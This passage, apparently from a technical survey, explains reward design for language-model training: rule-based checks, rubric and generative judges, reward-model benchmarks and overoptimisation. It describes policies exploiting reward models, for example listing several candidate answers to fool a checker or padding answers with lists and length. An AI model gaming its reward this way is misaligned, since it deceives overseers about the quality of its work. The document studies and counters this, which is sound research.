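Guo and colleagues give three reasons for not using a learned reward model here, whether it scores outcomes or steps. They had observed that policies exploit such models in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the reward model to keep up with the policy takes a lot of computation and complicates the whole procedure. The first reason matters most, since a longer run gives the policy more chances to find answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

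The rules work only because DeepSeek chose questions to suit them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a version of the same paper with a long supplement, lists the prompts used for reinforcement learning.

| Type of prompt | Number | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | The final answer matches the reference |
| Code | 17,000 competition problems and 8,000 bug fixes | The program passes the tests |
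| Science | 22,000 | The chosen option is correct |
| Logic | 15,000 | Automatic check of the answer |
| General helpfulness | 66,000 | A preference reward model |
| Harmlessness | 12,000 | A safety reward model |

DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. The science questions were all multiple choice, with four to eight options, so a model that guesses at random is right between 12.5% and 25% of the time. A rule that checks only the chosen option gives full reward to a correct guess.

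Even a rule-based check can take a lot of preparation. The original test cases for several thousand competition problems weren't public, so DeepSeek had an earlier language model write programs to generate test inputs. DeepSeek discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, then selected the ones that caught known incorrect solutions. Tests chosen this way may miss kinds of mistakes that weren't among those incorrect solutions.

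### What DeepSeek kept preference scores for

DeepSeek-R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution. DeepSeek-R1 therefore went through more training stages. It was first fine-tuned on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. Reinforcement learning followed, with rule-based rewards and a reward for the share of words in the right language. The third stage was fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, roughly a quarter of which were unrelated to reasoning. A second round of reinforcement learning then combined rule-based rewards with two learned reward models.

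The helpfulness reward model follows the InstructGPT method, but the preferences in its 66,000 pairs of answers came from the language model DeepSeek-V3 instead of people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order because their position can influence a language model's judgments. DeepSeek kept a pair only if the judgments, on average, favored one answer clearly enough, and it balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset. During training, the reward model scored only the final text for the user, so that it would interfere less with the reasoning.

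The safety reward model was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It scored one answer at a time, including the reasoning, which could contain harmful material even when the final text didn't.

DeepSeek used preference scores for only the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps. Guo and colleagues found that more steps could lead the model to exploit the preference reward. In the supplement's example, the helpfulness reward kept rising while results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, got worse.

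The table gives the model's scores at each stage. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a GPT-4 judge rates the model's answers above a baseline's.

| Test | R1-Zero | Readable examples | Reasoning training | More fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
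| SimpleQA (%) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The last stage raised the AlpacaEval score by 25 points and the Arena-Hard score by 17. That stage mixed both kinds of reward, so the gains can't be credited to the preference scores alone. But the earlier stage of reasoning training had raised the AlpacaEval score by only 6 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score, so the preference scores probably explain most of the gain. Part of the gain may be an artefact, because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs with a prompt in the Arena-Hard format, and the reward model therefore learned preferences much like those the benchmark measures.

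The final model answered about as many SimpleQA questions correctly as R1-Zero had. One would expect this if the rewards mostly improve reasoning, because a model can't work out an obscure date it never learned.

### When a checker can't recognise a right answer

Many factual questions have one correct answer that can be written in many ways. A program that looks for "0.5" may reject "one half", and one that looks for "New York City" may reject "NYC". *VerifyBench* (2025) notes that rule-based checkers need extensive hand-written rules and are often not robust. Developers have therefore begun to give a language model the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and use it to check whether the two answers mean the same thing.

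The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules to score answers wherever they apply, and a reward model to check free-form answers against a known correct answer. Having a reference answer makes judging much easier. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), which introduced DeepSeek's judging model DeepSeek-GRM, reports that the 27-billion-parameter version was more than 90% accurate on checkable questions when it was given the correct answer.

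*SearchArt* (2026), on training models for long web searches, applies the two methods in order. A program first tries an exact match, a numerical comparison or a comparison of sets. If these checks are inconclusive, typically because the answer uses a paraphrase, an alternative name or another language, a language model judge scores it between 0 and 1. Using the judge only for these cases saves computation, although its rewards are less stable, according to the paper.

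How much do a checker's mistakes matter? Suppose it rejects a share $a$ of correct answers and accepts a share $b$ of wrong ones. If the mistakes are random, the average reward is $1-a$ for a correct answer and $b$ for a wrong one, a difference of

$$(1-a) - b = 1 - a - b$$

If a verifier gives a reward of 1 or 0 and misjudges 10% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, correct answers still receive 0.8 more on average. The training signal is weaker but still favors correct answers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* takes a similar position, describing post-training in its subtitle as "robust to erroneous rewards".

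The calculation no longer holds when the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose the checker accepts any text that contains the reference answer. A policy can then list five candidate cities and get the full reward whenever one of them is right. This flaw might affect almost none of the answers at the start of training, so the measured error rate would be very low. But reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more common, so the rare exploit can become the usual answer.

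### Rubrics for advice and explanations

Requests for advice, essays or explanations have no reference answer to match. A preference reward model can score the responses, but its single number doesn't show what a response did well. Many developers now have a language model check the response against a rubric instead. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, and the model applies them one at a time.

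*DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write long research reports, gives each criterion a weight and has a judge mark it 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with blood pressure medicine. A rubric might give a weight of 5 to explaining the risk of combining the two, 3 to suggesting a pharmacist or doctor, and 1 to plain language. An answer that earns marks of 1, 0.5 and 1 has a weighted average of

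$$\frac{5 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 1}{9} = 0.83$$

A fluent answer that leaves out the risk but meets the other two criteria gets 0.44, though a rater in a hurry might well have preferred it.

A preference ranking can be used to write a rubric as well as to train a model that scores answers. In *RankBuffer* (2026), a language model writes three to five criteria for each prompt, with weights from 1 to 5. It bases them on seven answers from the Nectar preference dataset, ranked from best to worst by GPT-4.

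The judge, the model that applies the rubric, also makes mistakes, and smaller models often struggle with long instructions and many criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its judge beforehand. Several leading models grade each sample answer, and the researchers keep the median mark for each criterion to reduce the influence of any one model's error. The judge then earns a reward for reproducing those marks in the correct format. For criteria that a program can check, it must also extract the relevant value from the answer. The researchers do not supervise its written reasoning.

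Developers often combine rubrics with automatic checks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an action. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, for a total reward of 5 to 25. For some of the data, a program also awards 0 or 25. The researchers mix the rubric and program signals in a 9:1 ratio, and they say the programs help limit how much the policy exploits the judge.

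*Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) uses four kinds of reward. It checks questions with a fixed answer by exact matching and runs code against tests. For mathematics, logic and science questions whose correct answers can take many forms, a classifier decides whether an answer is equivalent to the reference. For search tasks, it trains a Bradley–Terry model on pairs, the same kind of reward model that OpenAI built in 2022.

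### Reward models that write before they judge

A scalar reward model, the kind used in InstructGPT, reads an answer once and outputs a number, so it cannot work through a calculation step by step before scoring the answer. A generative reward model uses the language model's ability to generate text to write an assessment before giving a verdict.

The prompt that DeepSeek used to label pairs for R1, for example, contains the user's request and two answers. The judge must first write its own answer, then compare the two given answers with its own, identify mistakes, and consider whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise. The judge ends with one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better", and a program extracts only the verdict.

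Prompting alone gives a mediocre judge, so developers train the judge by reinforcement learning on preference labels. Each training example is a pair of answers with a label showing which one is preferred. The judge writes several assessments of the pair and receives a reward for each one whose verdict matches the label. The reward is verifiable because the label serves as the correct answer.

Suppose the judge writes eight assessments and five reach the verdict that matches the label. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. GRPO gives those five assessments an advantage of 0.77 and the other three −1.29, so the judge becomes more likely to reason as it did in the five. If the label is wrong, training rewards whatever reasoning led to the wrong verdict.

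The judge described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) has 235 billion parameters, and NVIDIA trained it with eight assessments per pair and 128 pairs per batch. The data included HelpSteer3, which specialist annotators labelled, and votes from the public website LMArena. The judge's accuracy on two public benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, rose steadily during training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter judge of short stories agreed with its labels 60.0% of the time before training and 83.2% afterwards. Training it to imitate a larger model's assessments had raised this only to 64.7%.

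A correct verdict doesn't guarantee a sound assessment, because a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. This is the trace-error problem in a reward model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) addresses it by also using people's written comments. Its judges were more accurate than judges built from the same models but rewarded only for their verdicts.

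*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the shopping company Shopee, points out that RM-R1, an earlier generative reward model, must always pick a winner, whereas Shopee's version can rate two answers as tied. When a reference answer exists, the policy earns 1 if the reward model rates its answer at least as good as the reference, and 0 if not.

### Accuracy and cost

Written assessments seem to help large judges more than small ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that scalar models did better than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion while scalar models gained little from size. One plausible reason is that a small model's written reasoning may contain mistakes that lead it to the wrong verdict.

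Generative reward models require much more computation than scalar ones. If a policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, a scalar reward model reads them and writes nothing, while a generative one that compares every pair must write 120 assessments. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 120,000 tokens to judge the answers to one prompt, possibly more than the policy wrote. NVIDIA compared all pairs for the model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). Comparing each answer with one fixed opponent would reduce the number of assessments to 16. *AgentOmnia* (2026) calls computing generative rewards a primary bottleneck in large-scale training with rubrics.

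*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to avoid unnecessary reasoning. The system first produces five quick answers. If at least four agree, it accepts the shared answer. Otherwise, it writes several longer chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best. On the MATH dataset, 58% of problems needed only the quick answers.

| Version, tested on MATH | Accuracy (%) | Computation (trillion operations) | Time (seconds) |
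|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons only when needed | 78.4 | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| Always reasons | 75.2 | 23.4 | 3.4 |
| Reasons when needed, majority vote instead of scorer | 72.8 | 15.9 | 2.2 |

These figures amount to savings of about a third in both computation and time, though the paper's text gives 49% and 62%. The system was also more accurate than the version that always reasons, perhaps because long reasoning introduces mistakes on easy problems. The savings may be smaller for verdicts on essays or advice, where agreement among quick answers is less likely to mean they are right, because five confident judges can share a bias.

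### Do developers still train on human preferences?

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that DeepSeek no longer uses conventional scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. It instead uses rubrics and a generative reward model, with the policy itself as the judge. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's judging and answering together, using only a small, varied set of human annotations. DeepSeek says this makes the scoring highly robust. However, a policy that has learned a false claim will probably also accept it when judging, while a separate reward model trained on other data might not.

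NVIDIA still uses human preferences but has changed how it uses them. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a long stage of training with verifiable rewards across many tasks, then a stage for software engineering, and finally RLHF to improve instruction-following and the quality of interaction. For the next version, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained a specialist chat model mainly with RLHF, on data that included newly collected preferences. A generative judge compares each answer with a fixed one from Google's open model Gemma 4, and the reward is the average of the judge's scores on separate criteria, not one overall score. A penalty on the length of the judge's reasoning reduces the compute needed to run it.

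As of October 2026, at least one large developer was still collecting preference labels for chat. NVIDIA says it prefers generative judges because they generalise better than Bradley–Terry models, which reduces the risk that the policy will exploit the judges.

Expert labels can be particularly useful where general-purpose judges do badly. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to ask good questions about scientific papers, a task with no correct answer. Experts read papers and marked 572 questions on whether each required real thought, cited evidence and engaged with the paper's content. A reward model trained on these marks predicted them with 72% accuracy, without writing assessments. GPT-5, prompted without such training, reached 53%, where chance is 50%. The reward model was a frozen 20-billion-parameter language model with small added layers, which trained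 in under 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

Training with this reward model, which is right 72% of the time, evidently improved the policy but left it well short of the people whose judgements the reward model learned. Experts gave the policy's questions an average of 0.66 out of 3, compared with 0.80 for OpenAI's o3 and 1.57 for questions by human reviewers.

### How benchmarks test a reward model

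A benchmark item for a reward model contains a prompt and at least two answers whose relative quality is known. The reward model passes if it scores the better answer higher. The original RewardBench used pairs, and many models now score above 90% on it. Three later benchmarks make the choice harder in different ways.

RewardBench 2 gives the reward model four answers, usually one good and three bad, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A factuality item might have one accurate account of a historical event and three with a made-up detail. Other items test mathematics, precise instructions, safety and whether an answer stays on topic. Items in a separate group have several equally correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow, and test whether the model strongly favours one of them.

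JudgeBench tests judges on pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Both answers in a pair come from the same language model, which makes them similar in style. The test presents each pair in both orders to detect judges that favour an answer because of its position.

RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with one that contains a subtle error. Each answer appears in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in "easy" comparisons, and the wrong answer has it in "hard" ones. Xue and colleagues collected the following results, in percentages. Guessing would score 50%.

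| Reward model | Type | Mathematics | Code | Easy | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | Scalar | 60.6 | 54.5 | 89.0 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-Reward, 340 billion | Scalar | 59.8 | 59.4 | 81.0 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Xue and colleagues, 7 billion | Generative | 66.8 | 54.4 | 79.5 | 59.5 | 70.1 |
| Xue and colleagues, 32 billion | Generative | 80.0 | 66.5 | 86.0 | 70.7 | 79.2 |

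The 8-billion-parameter scalar model and the 7-billion-parameter generative model have the same average score. The scalar model does very well when the correct answer also has the better style, but worse than chance when the wrong answer does. The generative model's score drops less in that case. On code, both models do only slightly better than chance.

Nemotron-Reward's results show that size alone didn't solve the problem for scalar models from 2024. But Xue and colleagues don't include newer scalar models, such as Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on 26 million curated pairs, so their table can't show which type is better now. The ranking also depends on the benchmark. On the reasoning items of the original RewardBench, a scalar model from Cohere scored 97.7%, compared with 95.4% for Xue and colleagues' largest model and 83.8% for DeepSeek-GRM.

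### Whether a better judge trains a better policy

A benchmark measures a reward model on a fixed set of answers, but in training the answers change with the policy. Razin and colleagues had already shown that a scalar reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well it trains a policy. *AgentOmnia* also treats accuracy as insufficient for choosing a reward model, because an accurate model can still have the failures that do the most damage during training.

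Raychev and colleagues tested this for generative judges in creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, each labelled by which story had more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then froze it as the gold standard and used its verdicts to train two types of smaller judge, one that wrote out its reasoning before the verdict and one that gave only the verdict.

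At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than judges that gave only a verdict. The researchers then trained policies with both types of judge. The policy wrote two stories, the small judge compared them in both orders and chose one, and DPO trained the policy on that choice. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge was better at its peak, according to the gold judge.

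When the judge and policy each had 4 billion parameters, the best policy trained with the verdict-only judge had an Elo rating of 961, while the best one trained with the reasoning judge had a rating of 803. If the ratings follow the chess convention, the first policy would win about 71% of comparisons with the second. By step 460, the policy trained with the reasoning judge had fallen to 501. An untrained reasoning judge, though far less accurate, had produced a policy rated 542 by then.

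This result is limited evidence against written assessments in general. The gold judge was a verdict-only model, so it may share preferences or weaknesses with the other verdict-only judges. The reasoning judges were also trained with reinforcement learning, while the verdict-only judges were trained to imitate labels. A limited follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive. Finally, the task was fiction, so the judges couldn't use reasoning to find a wrong calculation.

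The same study found that increasing the size of verdict-only judges kept improving the policy, even when the judge was larger than the policy. Some intermediate checkpoints of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained better policies than later checkpoints that scored higher on the fixed test.

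## What happens when the score is optimised too far

In the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, some policies reached a peak and then got worse as training continued. This is called overoptimisation, where training keeps raising the learned score (the proxy reward) while the true preference it should track (the gold reward) levels off or falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

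### Why a high score selects for errors

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The top-scoring answer out of many usually scores highly for both reasons.

Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent random error with the same distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for this case. If quality $X$ and error $Z$ both average zero, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

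$$E[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

With equal variances, half of the score is quality and half is error. The table applies this to best-of-n.

| Answers sampled | Score of the chosen answer | Its true quality | True quality if rare large errors also occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
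| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.42 |

The second and third columns contain only the random errors. With more selection, the score overstates quality by a growing amount, but quality still rises, so random errors alone do not make further selection harmful.

The last column adds one flaw to the reward model. One answer in 1,000 has a quality of −2, but the reward model scores it at 8. A sample of ten answers rarely includes such an answer. A sample of 1,000 includes at least one 63% of the time, and it is then selected because it has the highest score.

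Gao and colleagues suggest how such flaws arise. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that length is good without limit. The policy then writes answers longer than any in that data, where the rule no longer holds. They saw this in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, where optimised policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

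### A reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimisation with human raters would take a very large number of labels, because the effects are small and have to be measured at many points. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. Because the gold model could score any answer without human raters, they could track the proxy and gold rewards throughout.

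The gold reward first rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and setting the initial policy's gold reward to zero, the researchers found that these formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets the initial gain per unit of distance, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gains turn into losses. Gao and colleagues attribute a shortfall in $\alpha$ to random error, as in the third column of the table above, and $\beta$ mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

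Setting the slope to zero gives the peak, which for best-of-n is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. At twice that distance the gain is gone. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold reward peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to a divergence of 4 nats, or choosing the best of about 150 answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The reward formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

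The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

### What changes the curve

Larger reward models gave higher gold rewards. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed nearly constant as reward model size increased, while $\beta$ fell smoothly. With a larger reward model, the gold reward therefore rose at about the same rate at first, but the policy could be optimised further before the gold reward began to fall.

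More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, barely below the 0.693 of a model that gives every answer the same score, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the reward model than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it was better to begin with, but both reached their peak gold reward at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The larger policy was evidently no better at finding the reward model's errors, though this comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards. Gao and colleagues caution that their formulas may fail for systems capable of deliberately manipulating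 the reward model.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward also began to fall at a much higher divergence. Some of this divergence comes from changes that affect neither the gold nor the proxy reward, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. This matters when interpreting WebGPT's results. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

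### Does the KL penalty help?

Ouyang and colleagues added a KL penalty to InstructGPT's training "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of most of their runs and tested it separately, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence from the initial policy, policies trained with the penalty had a higher proxy reward than those trained without it, but no measurable advantage in gold reward. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as if the researchers had stopped training sooner.

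The two papers conflict less than they seem to. In a run of fixed length, a penalty keeps the policy from moving as far past the peak, so it mitigates overoptimisation in that sense. InstructGPT's labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty, as one would expect if those models had gone too far. Gao's experiment is evidence against a stronger claim, that the penalty leads to better answers at the same distance. On that evidence, OpenAI could have obtained the same quality with no penalty and fewer episodes. Gao and colleagues add that their result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO's clipping also slows the policy down in every run, even without a penalty.

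Early stopping is the simplest remedy, but the developer can't tell when to stop from the proxy reward, which is still rising at that point. The developer can have people rate samples from successive checkpoints, or can measure the gold reward early in training, fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and extrapolate, which worked fairly well in Gao's tests. DeepSeek also stopped early, using preference rewards only briefly at the end of R1's training. Early stopping limits the damage from a reward model's errors but doesn't correct them.

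### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues could describe the effect of reward-model size neatly, but not that of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a law for it. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

They derive this from a simplified model. A large pool contains every possible answer, and the answers' true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The policy starts from a reference that knows nothing about the rewards, and may use the comparisons in any way it likes. Its average gain $\Delta$ then satisfies

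$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain $\Delta$ in two ways. For the KL budget, it uses the fact that if a policy is $K$ nats from the reference, its average of any quantity $f$ is at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the reference's average of $e^f$. Setting $f$ to $t$ times the reward above the mean gives $t\Delta \le K + t^2\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. The tightest bound is $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$, at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$.

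The bound from the data follows from counting answers. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which on average at most $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore at best pick the highest of about $2pM$ normal draws, and the expected maximum of $m$ such draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$.

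A simple procedure comes close to this upper bound. The developer picks about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compares every pair, which takes no more than $M$ comparisons and yields a complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws about $e^K$ of the relevant answers at random and returns the highest-ranked one. The procedure ranks only $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, while the bound allows for $2M$, so the gain can fall short of the bound by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ when it is limited by data. The law keeps the same form when the labels are noisy.

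The returns on data are small. If data are the limit and every comparison is relevant ($p = 1$), going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the gain by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 300{,}000}{\log 30{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{12.61}{10.31}} \approx 1.11$$

Collecting ten times as many labels raises the maximum gain by about 11%. If only one answer in a thousand is relevant, the same increase takes the effective number of comparisons from 30 to 300 and raises the maximum gain by almost 30%. Extra data therefore help most where little of the existing data applies, as with an unusual subject. The law also implies that ten times the data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation. It limits the gain but doesn't itself imply a fall, which happens when a policy is optimised against its proxy further than the data support.

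To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter NVIDIA reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its choices. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The fit remained good when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

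The experiment shows clearly that returns diminish steeply, but the exact form is less certain. A curve in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, practically the same as the square-root curve, although the results for the larger proxies with noise-free labels favoured the square root. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so they can't separate the value of more labels from that of more varied questions. They also didn't train any policies.

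### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust any answer they score very differently. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, varying the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

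Suppose all five models score answer A at 2, while four score answer B at 1 and the fifth scores it at 7. B has the higher mean, 2.2 to 2, because of a single outlier. A has the higher minimum, 2 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from each mean also puts A ahead, 2 to −0.68.

Their set-up followed Gao's, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, but they also reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimisation. With the noisy labels, ensembles reached a final gold reward about 75% higher than single reward models did. In PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed it without visibly reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which reduced performance considerably.

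Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference labels. They pretrained the language model T5 five times with different random seeds and turned each copy into five reward models. At a given size, all 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more and tended to overrate the same answers.

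An ensemble therefore works better if its members come from separate pretraining runs. Summaries selected using the largest of these reward models beat the supervised model's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five. Separate pretraining runs take a lot of compute, and Coste's ensemble used only one.

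Even the best ensembles of reward models didn't stop policies from exploiting errors that all the members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant with PPO, roughly 50% of its answers were in list format, compared with about 8% in the human-labelled data. The preferred answers in that data contained lists no more often than the rejected ones. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency instead, summaries became short and left out numbers, because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

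A formula shows why adding members doesn't solve this. If $J$ reward models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their mean error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 60% of its original value, and no number of models can take it below 50%. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, also prove that a shared error can't be detected from the models' scores alone. If every model overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if people really valued lists one point more. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or a program that checks answers.

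In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Using five instead of one to pick solutions to school mathematics problems raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points, and no pessimistic or weighted rule for combining their scores was clearly better than the plain mean. The model writing the solutions was very weak, and only about 3% of its solutions were correct, so the size of the benefit may be quite different elsewhere.

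### Fresh labels on the current policy

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers it learned from. The direct response is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current answers and retrain. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if a developer covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

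Four rounds would add about $1.4\,\beta d$. The benefit is greatest for policies that move far from their starting point, and each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. Retraining does not reduce the random errors behind $\alpha$. The formula assumes that both coefficients stay the same from round to round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds with small models, again with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. After the first round, policies that moved more than about 200 nats from the start fell below their initial gold reward. By the fourth round this no longer happened. Training the reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked best. Pooling adds data, but fresh labels also help in themselves, because using only the newest comparisons, with no increase in the amount, was still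 much better than a single round. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

The choice of starting policy also mattered, and returning to the SFT model in every round was safest. Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the latest policy, but once it had overoptimised, it didn't recover, even with a better reward model. Long training had narrowed the range of its answers, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting over does give up the progress of earlier rounds, and repeated labelling costs money.

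### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. They used DPO and two variants with other loss functions, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. For each, they tried seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 then compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

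As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. Under loose constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a curve of the best-of-n form fitted them about as well. The smallest models overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Correcting for length didn't remove the problem.

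An example from Rafailov and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two labels, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy gives these two answers equal probability. A policy can do this by splitting its probability evenly between them, or by always giving the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the loss leaves much of the policy undetermined, and training can shift probability towards answers that no label supports.

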